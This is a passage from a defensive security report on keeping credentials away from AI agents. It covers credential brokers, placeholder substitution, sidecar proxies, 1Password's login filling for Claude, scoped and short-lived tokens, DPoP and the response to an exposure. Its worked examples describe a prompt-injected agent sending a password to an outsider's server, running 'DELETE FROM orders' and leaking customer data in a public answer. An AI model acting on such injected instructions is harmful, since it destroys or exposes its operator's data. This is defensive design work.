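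A harness could run the same monitors on each tool call before sending it. Honeytokens would be the easiest to adapt, since a legitimate call has no reason to contain a decoy. Token monitoring would be harder to adapt, because the model copies the password with the same certainty whether the command goes to the company's database or to the outsider's server.

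## Letting an agent use a credential it cannot read

A credential broker lets an agent log in without the model receiving the password, so the model can't write the password in any tool call. The broker is trusted software outside the agent that holds the password and either adds it to the agent's requests or logs in on the agent's behalf.

### What the agent must not be able to read

The agent should be able to cause an action that requires the credential, while no text it can read contains the credential. If R is the set of all such texts and s is the secret, then

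∀ r ∈ R : s ⊄ r

R includes more than the current context. An agent that can run commands can print any file or environment variable it has access to, so R includes all of these and every response its tools could return. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that if an operator loads a secret from a secrets manager into the agent's environment, code written by the agent can still read it. A company that moves its passwords into a vault but loads them into environment variables at start-up therefore doesn't meet the definition.

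The formula also doesn't cover encoded copies and substitutes. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a broker that must also keep "any functional equivalent" from the agent, such as a reusable session token.

Some brokers do let the agent read a token, but one that works only for that agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a broker, written in about 160 lines of Python, whose tokens expire quickly and work only if the holder can prove the agent's cryptographic identity. In the test, a thief could reuse a stolen token in an ordinary set-up but not with the broker.

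### Four designs

| Design | What the agent supplies | Where the credential enters | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool with its own credential | A task, such as "test the login" | Inside the tool | Someone has to build the tool |
| Reference replaced at run time | A placeholder | At the edge of the agent's environment | The program must send the credential unchanged |
| Proxy that adds a header | A request with no credential | Inside the proxy | The proxy must be able to read the request |
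| Browser autofill | A request to sign in | In the web page, while the agent is not reading it | Scripts on the page can read it |

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives the example of a tool for git, the program developers use to track code changes. The agent sends the tool a git command, and the tool forwards it to a service outside the agent's environment. That service adds the credential, contacts the code repository and returns the output.

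Placeholders let an agent use existing programs without a special tool. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* describes how this works in Managed Agents, a service that runs agents in a sandbox (an isolated environment):

1. A developer stores a key for Notion, a note-taking service, in Anthropic's vault under the name `NOTION_API_KEY`, with `api.notion.com` as its only permitted host.
2. The sandbox gets an environment variable with that name, which holds a meaningless placeholder.
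3. The agent runs a program that reads the variable and puts the placeholder in its request.
4. As the request leaves the sandbox, Anthropic's software checks the host and replaces the placeholder with the key.

A proxy needs no placeholder, because it adds the whole header. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes this design for nine agents at a healthcare company. An audit there had found 12 API keys in one agent's shell start-up file. In the new design, a second container, known as a sidecar, runs beside each agent and holds its credentials:

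1. The agent sends its request for Claude to `localhost:8443/v1/messages`, an address on the same machine, without a key.
2. The sidecar checks the request against limits on destination, size and frequency.
3. It adds the API key and forwards the request to `api.anthropic.com`.
4. It passes the response back to the agent.

The sidecar can add the key because the agent sends the request directly to it. If the agent's program instead opens an encrypted connection to the final destination, a proxy in between receives only encrypted data. For the proxy to add a header, the operator has to make the agent's environment trust the proxy's certificate, so that the proxy can decrypt each request and encrypt it again.

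Maiti calls the architecture "deployed", but a later section of the paper lists the sidecar as part of a system the company was still moving to. The newest machine image the paper describes, from March 2026, still kept credentials in files. The paper's results from 90 days of operation therefore don't show how well the sidecar works.

### The database example with a login tool

A placeholder probably wouldn't work for the database password in the running example. The database uses port 5432, the usual port for PostgreSQL, and by default a PostgreSQL client doesn't send the password itself. It sends a response computed from the password and a random challenge, so using a placeholder would produce the wrong response. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* mentions a customer, KERNEL, whose agent uses the placeholder method to query company databases. The method covers programs that send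 their key in a web request, so KERNEL presumably reaches its databases through web requests.

A tool with its own credential avoids the problem:

1. An administrator runs the tool as a separate service with permission to read `secret/myapp/database`, and removes that permission from the agent's own Vault token.
2. The model calls the tool with the name of the failing job.
3. The tool looks up the database's address in its own settings, fetches the password from Vault and tries to log in.
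4. It discards the database's reply and returns "accepted", "rejected" or "unreachable".
5. Since the password in Vault works, the agent edits the job to fetch it from there at each start.
6. A colleague reviews the change, and the job then runs under its own identity.

The exchange looks like this:

```json
{"tool": "test_job_login",
 "arguments": {"job": "nightly-orders"}}
```

```json
{"login_with_vault_password": "accepted"}
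```

The agent may still read the outdated password in the job's configuration file, but the database no longer accepts it. A false bug report about a new database address has no effect on the login test, because the tool has no field for an address.

The review in the last step matters because the job receives the password when it runs. An injected instruction could lead the agent to add a line to the job that prints the password or sends it to an outsider, which would expose the password without any call to `read_secret`. The agent also shouldn't run the job in its own environment to check the repair, since any debug output would come back to the model. Instead, the scheduler can report whether the job succeeded.

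### Why the credential needs a fixed destination

If the login tool accepted an address, the agent could read the false bug report and pass the outsider's address to the tool, which would try to log in there. Many PostgreSQL clients send the password itself if the server requests it, so the outsider's server could get it that way. The outsider would then have the password, even though the model had never read it and the definition above still held.

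A broker therefore has to limit which hosts can receive each credential. Anthropic strongly recommends listing the permitted hosts, although developers can choose "unrestricted" for programs whose destinations they can't predict. With that setting, an injected instruction could make the agent send the placeholder to any server the sandbox can reach, and Anthropic's software would replace the placeholder with the real key on the way.

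A list of hosts doesn't stop an agent from posting a GitHub token in a public issue on GitHub. If the agent put the placeholder in the issue's text, the broker would replace it with the real token. Anthropic lets developers prevent this by limiting replacement to request headers, where most services expect a key. GitHub would then receive the placeholder as ordinary text. Without this setting, the broker replaces placeholders in both the headers and the body.

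CapSeal, a broker by Jin and colleagues, restricts requests further by checking the host, the path, the type of request and the structure of its contents. It also rejects login headers supplied by the agent, because an attacker could otherwise give the agent a key to the attacker's own account at an approved service and have it upload the company's files there. For remote logins over SSH, CapSeal compares the server's cryptographic key with a stored copy, so another machine that takes over the server's name can't pass as the original.

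In tests with scripted attempts to extract an API key, two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it every time, and CapSeal never leaked it. The tests of CapSeal's limits on where credentials can be sent don't show whether those limits work, because none of the three systems sent a credential to an unauthorised place.

### Printed variables, echoes, errors and redirects

If the broker replaces placeholders with real credentials outside the sandbox, an agent that prints its environment variables sees only the placeholders. Without a broker, an operator can at least remove variables that look like credentials before starting the agent. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* does this, but warns that an attacker who knows of a secret in the project's files can still get the agent to read it.

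A service can also send the credential back in its response. OpenAI's *Shell* documents a feature in which the model writes a name such as `$API_KEY`, and separate software inserts the real value in requests to approved domains. In the sample code, the approved domain is httpbin.org, a test service that replies with the headers it receives. The sample asks the model to call this service with the key and report what it sees.

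If the software inserts the key as described, the reply will contain it. OpenAI says that raw values don't appear in the model's context. For that to be true, something would have to remove the key from the reply, but the documentation describes no such step. The sample key is harmless, though a developer who adapted the code could use a real one.

Anthropic says its replacement works only on outgoing requests. If a program exchanges the stored secret for a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox unredacted. A key echoed in a response would presumably also arrive unredacted. CapSeal removes credentials from responses, and a broker is well placed to do this because it has the exact value to search for. But an exact search could miss the key if a service returned it in Base64.

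Error messages can have the same effect, as a browser study shows. Gautam, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret*, modified Firefox so that a password manager could fill in a random placeholder, which the browser replaced with the password just before sending the form. This kept the password from malicious scripts on the page. The researchers then found a way around the basic idea:

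1. A script changes the form so that it goes to another page on the same website.
2. It renames the password field "username".
3. The browser sees the correct website and inserts the password.
4. The website replies that no user with that name exists, and displays the password as the name.

The remedy is to store the exact address and field name for each password and insert the password only there. An agent's broker faces the same problem whenever an approved service repeats part of a request in an error message. Discarding the original message, as the login tool does, is safer than trying to remove secrets from it, but gives the agent less information for diagnosing the fault.

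The broker also has to check every redirect address against its list of approved hosts. An approved server may redirect a request to a different host, and many programs follow redirects automatically. If the broker does this with the login header still attached, the new host receives the credential. Replacing the placeholder with the credential at the sandbox's edge should handle this well, because the agent's program makes a fresh request to the new host, which then gets only the placeholder.

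### The Corvic experiment

Corvic AI tested several of these cases on its own product, Corvic Security Vault, in September 2026. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with the product, which gives an agent's code the name of a connection to an outside service and adds the credential only to requests for that service's host.

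The researchers ran test code in the product's sandbox with one connection at a time, either to GitHub or to FRED, an economic data service run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of each test beforehand, and all 16 tests that they scored matched.

The positive control checked that the broker worked. The code asked GitHub for the current user's details without supplying a credential, and GitHub returned an authenticated account. For the negative controls, the code called services that repeat the headers they receive, and found no credential in their replies. It also called OpenAI's interface, which replied that the request had no login. The positive control was needed because a broker that never added credentials would also have passed the negative controls.

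Other probes looked for credentials inside the sandbox. None of its 20 environment variables matched the patterns for common credentials, and none of 12 usual locations for credential files existed. The code also tried to reach Amazon's and Google's cloud metadata services, which can issue credentials to programs on a cloud machine and would let an agent bypass the broker. Both attempts timed out. Maiti's network rules, by contrast, allow the security-audit agents to reach Google's metadata service, so those agents may be able to get a credential that the sidecar doesn't hold.

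The FRED connection failed to log in, but nothing leaked. Corvic's software had stored the key for use in a header, but FRED expects it in the web address, so it returned a missing-key error. The count of 16 appears to include GitHub's successful login and leave out FRED's failed one, because Kenney and colleagues separately scored whether connections worked and whether they were secure.

The failure also weakens part of the security evidence. Nothing in the FRED experiment shows that the broker ever attached a credential, so the absence of one in the echo services' replies doesn't prove that the broker withheld it. The GitHub experiment repeated the test with a working connection and two echo services, and provides better evidence that the broker withholds the key from hosts that are not on the connection's list. Both experiments used only unlisted echo services, so they don't show what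 happens when a listed host sends the key back.

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats with and without the vault. Each score is likelihood times impact, both rated from one to five, so the maximum is 25.

| Threat | Without the vault | With the vault |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 25 | 12 |
| Credential sent to the wrong host | 20 | 4 |
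| Credential found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Leak through logs or errors | 16 | 8 |
| Wrongly configured connection | 9 | 6 |

These scores are the researchers' judgements about their own company's product, and the experiments measured none of them directly. The order is still plausible, with excessive permissions as the largest remaining risk, because a broker that hides a token doesn't reduce what the token allows.

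The researchers left a good deal untested, including:

- redirects, and DNS rebinding, in which a permitted name starts to point to a different machine
- the capture of tokens during OAuth renewal
- MCP sessions and browser tools
- an attacker who has taken over an approved service
- encryption, storage, separation between customers, and the completeness of audit logs.

The probes were also ordinary code, not a language model under attack. Kenney and colleagues consider a standard prompt-injection benchmark the most valuable next test. They chose the 16 probes deliberately rather than sampling them, so a perfect result can't provide a failure rate. It supports only the narrower conclusion that one broker did what its makers intended in a handful of important cases.

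### 1Password for Claude

Websites with a login form need another approach, because the password has to appear in the page. 1Password, which sells a password manager, describes how its software fills in logins for Claude:

1. Claude reaches a login page and asks 1Password for access, with a short reason if it likes.
2. The 1Password desktop app shows the user the matching logins. The user can approve one, choose another or refuse.
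3. The app sends the approved login over an encrypted channel to 1Password's browser extension.
4. Claude stops reading the page. The extension checks that the page matches a website saved with the login, fills in the form and submits it.
5. If the submission works, Claude continues on the signed-in page. If it fails, the extension clears the fields before Claude looks at the page again.

Claude receives only the login's title, user name and saved websites, and whether each step succeeded. The approval lasts for one session. The extension keeps the login encrypted in memory and deletes it when the task ends, or after nine hours at most.

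The site check would stop many of the phishing pages that deceived agents in CredLeakBench, because a fake bank's domain doesn't match the saved address. It also doesn't depend on how persuasive an email is. The approval prompt gives the user a chance to notice a request that makes no sense for the task, but users who see many prompts may stop reading them. Someone also has to be present to approve each request, so the design doesn't suit jobs that run overnight.

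1Password lists four risks that it accepts:

- An attacker who already controls the user's Mac can interfere with the protections.
- A compromised Claude app could request logins, although the user would still have to approve each one.
- After submission, the website and any script on the page have the password.
- Claude can act within the signed-in account, and 1Password doesn't control what it does there.

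Gautam and colleagues' browser would reduce the exposure to scripts, because the real password never appears in the page. But it requires changes to the browser, whereas 1Password works with an extension. 1Password's description also doesn't cover what happens if a website accepts the form and then displays the password on the next page. Anthropic's *Get started with 1Password for Claude* says that 1Password checks for exposed credentials after filling a login, but doesn't explain how. The integration is in beta for paying Claude users on macOS and handles only logins and one-time codes.

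In *Securing the agentic future*, Srinivas (2025) said that 1Password would not provide raw credentials through MCP, partly because nobody can reliably take a secret back after it enters a model's context. HashiCorp's Vault server does provide them, but its tutorial includes a warning.

### What the large platforms do now

Anthropic and OpenAI offer placeholders in the environments they host, but developers who run their own sandbox have to supply the broker themselves. OpenAI advises these developers to route requests through a broker where possible. OpenAI's own software still needs a key inside the sandbox. The agent's code can read that key, but the key only allows the sandbox to connect to OpenAI.

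Foundry, Microsoft's platform for agents, handles logins outside the agent's code. *Building Agents that Act on Your Behalf with Toolboxes in Foundry* (Microsoft, 2026) explains that a developer chooses the login method when connecting a tool. Foundry then obtains and renews the tokens on its own servers and keeps each user's tokens separate. For services that use a fixed API key, Microsoft says the agent never sees the secret.

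Google's arrangement is also called a broker, but it works differently. According to Google Cloud, its auth manager stores the credential and returns it to the agent, whose software framework attaches it to the request. The model doesn't need to read the credential, but the credential enters the agent's program, so an agent that can run code in the same environment might be able to find it. Google's *Agent Identity Auth Manager for ADK* lists the feature as a preview release.

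AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* says that Amazon's service helps keep long-term secrets and refresh tokens (which can obtain new access tokens) away from agents. Agents may still receive short-lived access tokens. The service also supports API keys, which often last for years, and AWS offers code annotations that fetch a key and supply it automatically. Whether the agent can read the key depends on where that code runs, so developers shouldn't assume the key is hidden from it.

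The open-source agent OpenClaw includes a proxy that can give commands placeholders instead of secrets, but it is off by default. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a sandbox setup in which the operator stores only a reference, such as `op://Work/Anthropic/credential`. When Docker's proxy needs the value, software on the host machine uses the reference to fetch it from 1Password, and the sandbox receives a placeholder.

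These are the companies' own descriptions, and there is little published evidence on how well such brokers withstand attacks, apart from Corvic's small test of its own product. A developer can check the basic claim in a few minutes by storing a fake key and asking the agent to print its environment and call an echo service.

### The costs of a broker

The main drawback is the work of setting up each service. Someone has to record which hosts may receive the credential and where it belongs in the request, and the FRED failure shows how easy it is to get the placement wrong. A custom tool also has to be programmed. A proxy that decrypts traffic needs its certificate in every agent's environment, and some programs ignore the usual proxy settings. Anthropic gives the example of Node.js, whose built-in function for web requests ignores them by default.

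Placeholders work less well with unusual login methods. Amazon's cloud services expect a signature computed from the key, so a program that has only a placeholder computes the wrong signature. Other programs won't start unless the key has the expected format. Docker's *Credentials* describes a custom placeholder for such programs but labels the feature experimental. When a program has to exchange a secret for a token, Anthropic tells developers to make the exchange themselves and store the token in the vault, where they have to replace it whenever it expires.

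Ordinary websites vary less in how they send a password. Gautam and colleagues tested their placeholder on 573 login pages from popular sites, and 554 (97%) sent the same request as they did in an unmodified browser. Eleven of the other 19 sent a hash computed from the placeholder, so the website would reject the login. The remaining eight altered the placeholder before sending it, so the browser could no longer recognise it.

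Speed is a minor concern. CapSeal added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request and 0.21 milliseconds to an SSH command on a local network, while a model typically takes seconds to respond.

A broker also gathers many credentials in one place, and Jin and colleagues call theirs "a high-value target". Their guarantees don't cover an attacker with full control of the machine. They suggest running the broker in a hardware-protected area of the processor, but their prototype doesn't do this yet. Attackers have already targeted this kind of software. Anthropic lists LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to language models, as one way to add credentials, and Jin and colleagues cite a supply-chain attack on it, in which intruders tampered with software that other people install.

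Hosted services face the same danger. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their AI applications, and advised them to replace their credentials.

Credentials are no safer without a broker, because they sit in start-up files and environment variables that each agent can read. A company can instead give each agent its own sidecar, so that an intruder who takes over one sidecar gets only the credentials that agent needs. The company then has more sidecars to update, and an intruder who reaches the system that supplies them with credentials can still get all the credentials.

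## Limiting what a stolen or misused credential can do

A credential broker determines who holds the database password, but it does not change what the database allows anyone who logs in with that password to do. This is why Kenney and colleagues scored excessive permissions as the largest remaining risk after they put a vault between the agent and its credentials.

Suppose the company adds a query tool to the database example. The tool fetches the password from Vault, logs in, runs whatever query the model wrote and returns the result. An outsider hides an instruction in a bug report, and the agent follows it:

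```json
{"tool": "query_orders",
 "arguments": {"sql": "DELETE FROM orders"}}
```

```json
{"rows_deleted": 48210}
```

The orders are gone even though neither message contains the password. Another instruction could make the agent look up customers' names and addresses and include them in its public answer to the report. The outsider never learns `j3ffAlb3rts0n` and doesn't need it for either attack.

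### Which measure limits which event

A thief may obtain a working copy of a credential, or a prompt-injected agent may misuse one through the broker to damage data or send it out. Measures that work well against one of these threats can be useless against another.

| Measure | Thief has a copy | Injected agent deletes records | Injected agent sends out query results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope, such as one table | Limits what the thief can reach | Limits the loss to that table | Limits the leak to that table |
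| Read-only account | Prevents changes, but not reading | Prevents it | No effect |
| Short lifetime | Helps if the thief is slow | No effect if the broker renews the credential | No effect if the broker renews the credential |
| Credential issued per task | Copy stops working when the task ends | Limits the agent to that task's permissions | Limits the agent to that task's permissions |
| Approval of high-risk actions | No effect if the thief bypasses the tool | Prevents it if the approver refuses | Prevents it if publishing needs approval |
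| Limits on outbound destinations | May prevent the theft, but not later use | No effect | Blocks unlisted destinations |

Limiting a credential's scope matters in all three cases. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting each access token to the minimum privileges its use requires. A token should work at only one server if possible, and only for certain actions on certain data. The server has to check these limits on every request. The company could similarly use a database account that can read the orders table but not change it. A database view that leaves out names and addresses would also reduce what the agent could leak. For the Vault MCP server, HashiCorp advises giving each user an individual token with minimal permissions, never a shared or root token.

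Administrators may not know in advance which permissions an agent will need. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a paper from the US standards agency NIST (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), lists this as an open question. The nightly job's needs are fairly clear, since a failed login gives the agent no reason to delete orders. A general office assistant is harder to plan for, and its administrators will probably add permissions whenever a task fails. OWASP calls this "scope creep" in its list of common risks for MCP.

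Issuing a separate credential for each task helps keep permissions from accumulating. Vault can create a database account when a task starts and remove it when the task ends, so a permission added for one task doesn't carry over to the next. Investigators can also use the account name to tell which task a query came from.

Approval is useful for actions that are occasionally necessary but damaging if done wrong. Kenney and colleagues recommend it for transfers, deletions, publication outside the company, privilege changes, bulk exports, changes to live systems and costly calls. The approver should see the actual query and how many rows it affects, because the agent's explanation may repeat what the attacker wrote. In its own prompts, 1Password similarly treats any text from Claude about a login request as an unverified claim and displays it as plain text.

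Many checks don't need a person. Kenney and colleagues want ordinary software to check each request's destination, type, format and volume, and whether the user is allowed to make it. A limit of 100 rows per query would have stopped the deletion above. The same limit would only slow down an agent that copied the table in small batches, unless the company also limited the total number of rows. HashiCorp recommends rate limits on the Vault MCP server to prevent overload, and these would also slow an agent that tried to read every secret it could reach.

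In this example, outbound limits can't stop customer data from leaving through the bug report page, because the company must let the agent reach that page to answer the report. Requiring approval for public answers would cover this gap. Outbound limits on the agent also don't stop a thief who connects from another machine, so the database should accept connections only from the company's own network.

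### A 90-day key and a 15-minute token

Short lifetimes work best against slow thieves. Suppose a thief copies a credential at a random moment in its lifetime L and first tries it after a delay d. The chance that it still works is

P = 1 − d/L if d is less than L, and 0 otherwise.

| Delay before first use | 90-day key still works | 15-minute token still works |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Almost 100% | 98.9% |
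| 5 minutes | Almost 100% | 66.7% |
| 1 hour | 99.95% | 0% |
| 12 hours | 99.4% | 0% |
| 30 days | 66.7% | 0% |

On average, the thief has 45 days left with the key and seven and a half minutes with the token. This difference is decisive for a credential found in an old log. The thieves in the Dragos study tried their first stolen keys within hours, by which time a 15-minute token would have expired. The formula slightly understates the risk for agents, though, because an agent usually fetches a token just before using it, so a stolen copy tends to have most of its lifetime left.

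Fifteen minutes is long enough for automated theft. If the stolen token goes straight to a script that reads 1,000 orders a second, the script can copy all 48,210 orders in about 48 seconds. Deleting the table takes one command. The cloud-vault theft that Microsoft observed took about five minutes.

A short token lifetime also doesn't stop a prompt-injected agent that works through a broker, because the broker obtains a new token when the old one expires.

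### When the refresh token leaks too

Users would not tolerate signing in every 15 minutes, so many OAuth systems issue a short-lived access token for using the service and a longer-lived refresh token that the client uses to get new access tokens. One of the agent skills that Chen and colleagues examined printed both tokens.

A thief with only the access token loses access after 15 minutes. If the thief also has a refresh token that is valid for 90 days and has no other protection, they can obtain 8,640 access tokens in a row, which is as good as having the 90-day key. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent all the access the user granted the client.

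One remedy is refresh token rotation:

1. Each time a client uses a refresh token, the authorization server (the server that issues tokens) sends back a new one and cancels the old one.
2. A thief uses the stolen refresh token before the agent's software does, and receives the new one.
3. The agent's software later sends the old token, which no longer works.
4. The server now knows that two parties have had the same token. It can't tell which is the thief, so it revokes the active refresh token.
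5. The thief can't renew any more, and the user has to grant access again.

The third step never happens if the agent has finished its task and its software doesn't renew again. The server then receives only the thief's renewals, which look normal. Lodderstedt and colleagues also recommend that refresh tokens expire after a period without use, but a thief can prevent that by continuing to renew. It is safer to keep the refresh token in the broker, where the agent can't read it.

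### Tokens that need a key

A better defence against copying is a token that works only together with a private key. The standards call such a token sender-constrained. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one version for web requests:

1. The client creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and sends the public key with its request for a token.
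2. The authorization server issues a token linked to that public key.
3. For every request, the client uses the private key to sign a new proof. The proof covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
4. The service checks that the signature fits the key linked to the token and that the proof names the right address. If either check fails, it refuses the request.

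The token is useless by itself to anyone who reads it in a log, a chat or an email, because they can't sign a proof.

DPoP would also help in the example where an outsider used a false bug report to tell the agent that the database had moved. That database accepts only a password, but the company could put a web service that uses DPoP in front of it. If the agent's software then sent a token and a proof to the outsider's server, the outsider could try them at the real service. The service would accept an ordinary bearer token, but it would refuse this one because the proof contains the address of the outsider's server.

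Limiting the token to one server gives weaker protection here. It works if the client requests a new token for the address it is about to contact, because the real service would reject a token meant for the outsider's server. If the client sends a token it already had for the real service, the outsider can use it there. Fett and colleagues consider such limits too cumbersome for many systems, while Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend using them with sender-constrained tokens.

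Mutual TLS can also tie a token to a private key, using the encrypted connection itself. In ordinary TLS, which secures most web traffic, only the server proves its identity with a certificate. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, by Campbell, Bradley and colleagues, describes how the authorization server links a token to the client's certificate, usually by including the certificate's hash. The service compares that hash with the certificate on the connection and must reject the request if they differ. When the client replaces its certificate, its old tokens stop working and it must request new ones. A broker that decrypts the agent's traffic needs to hold the certificate's private key, because the broker, not the agent, connects to the service.

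Both methods fail if the thief also gets the key. An agent that can read any file on the developer's machine might send out the token and the key together, so the key should be kept in the broker or in hardware that prevents its export. Even then, according to Fett and colleagues, an attacker who can run code inside the client can use it to sign new proofs while the client is online. The attacker could also create proofs with future dates and copy them elsewhere for later use, unless the service requires each proof to contain a recent, unpredictable value.

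An injected agent is in much the same position as that attacker, because its own software signs its requests. DPoP's proof doesn't cover the body of a request, so if queries travel in the body, the signature is as valid for a query that deletes every order as for a harmless one. Sender-constrained tokens therefore protect well against theft but don't prevent misuse through the agent. They also need support from the service, and many services still accept only a password or a plain API key.

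### What to do after an exposure

Suppose the agent read the database password at 10:02 and a developer finds it in a public answer at 16:00. The administrator should then take these steps:

1. Revoke the old password by changing it in the database, and close any open connections. PostgreSQL doesn't end existing sessions when a password changes.
2. Complete the rotation by storing the new password in Vault, where the repaired job will fetch it at its next start. The administrator should do this without the agent's help, or the new password may end up in the same context as the old one.
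3. Search the database's logs for every login since 10:02, especially from unfamiliar addresses, and check what each session did. A thief may have created another account, which would survive the change of password.
4. Look for copies in saved histories, monitoring traces and the other places where they collect, and delete them.

The order matters because the first step makes every copy of the password useless, including those nobody finds. That step may also interrupt the job. Waiting until the evening to avoid this can be reasonable if the password has only been exposed to a provider that the company cleared to handle it, but not once the password is public.

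Tokens can be harder to revoke than passwords. The administrator has to revoke the refresh token as well as the access token, and even then the revocation may not take effect immediately. Campbell and colleagues explain that a service can check some tokens without contacting the authorization server. Such a service may not learn of the revocation and may accept the token until it expires. This is another reason to keep access tokens short-lived.

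Deleting the conversation doesn't stop the database from accepting the password from anyone who has a copy. It can also destroy the best record of what happened, since the conversation shows which tool calls contained the password and where those calls sent it. An investigator should save the conversation somewhere with restricted access before anyone deletes it.

The third step depends on logs that the company set up beforehand. OWASP lists missing logs as a separate risk and recommends detailed, unalterable records of tool calls. Each time 1Password releases a login to Claude, for example, it records the release in the account's usage history. Kenney and colleagues advise removing login headers, cookies and secrets in web addresses from such logs, which would otherwise hold further copies of the secrets. They also recommend rehearsing how to revoke and rotate credentials. A company that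 has never changed its database password may discover only during an incident that other programs use it too.

### Guidance from OWASP, the IETF and NIST

MCP01, the first entry in OWASP's beta list for MCP, covers token mismanagement and secret exposure: credentials written into code, long-lived tokens, and secrets stored in model memory or protocol logs. Attackers may retrieve them through prompt injection, a compromised context, or debugging records. LatticeFlow AI, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems, has turned the entry into specific controls, including storing secrets in a vault and supplying them only at run time. The running example follows that advice and still exposes the password, so the advice works only if the vault supplies the secret to something other than the model.

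OWASP's 2025 guidance for language model applications comes closer to distinguishing custody from authority. As Kenney and colleagues summarise it, developers should handle privileged operations in code instead of giving tokens to the model, run tools with the user's own permissions, and grant the minimum scope. All of OWASP's guidance is advisory, but a customer can make it binding by writing it into a contract.

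The OAuth standards, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), use stricter language but are also voluntary. They matter for agents because MCP uses OAuth as its main method of authorisation, as Booth and colleagues point out. Lodderstedt and colleagues say that servers "should" use sender-constrained access tokens, which leaves room for exceptions. They prohibit outright an old method in which a user gives an application a password to exchange for a token, because the password can then leak from more places. Typing a password into a chat so that an agent can sign in creates the same risk.

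Software doesn't always enforce this advice. Django OAuth Toolkit is a library for adding OAuth to websites, and its *RFC 9700 Security Best Current Practice* documents a switch for each recommendation the toolkit covers. The switches are currently off by default so that existing applications keep working.

*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is draft NIST guidance for US federal agencies and their cloud providers. It proposes limits on where each token works and standard token lifetimes, which can vary with how well a system can revoke tokens or detect theft. Following the guidance is voluntary unless government policy, a contract or a grant requires it. It concentrates on digitally signed tokens, so an ordinary database password falls outside its main scope. NIST stopped taking comments on the draft in January 2026 but has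 not yet published a final version.

NIST offers less guidance on agents specifically. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* is a project to adapt the government's main catalogue of security controls to AI, including single agents and groups of agents. (An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) The overlays for agents are still in development.

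The paper by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions, including how to revoke an agent's keys and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). The NCCoE, the NIST centre that runs the project, has published a summary of the comments and is still collecting feedback, according to its page *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It plans to produce a practical guide with worked examples, but for now a company has to assemble its own rules from the OAuth standards and general security practice.
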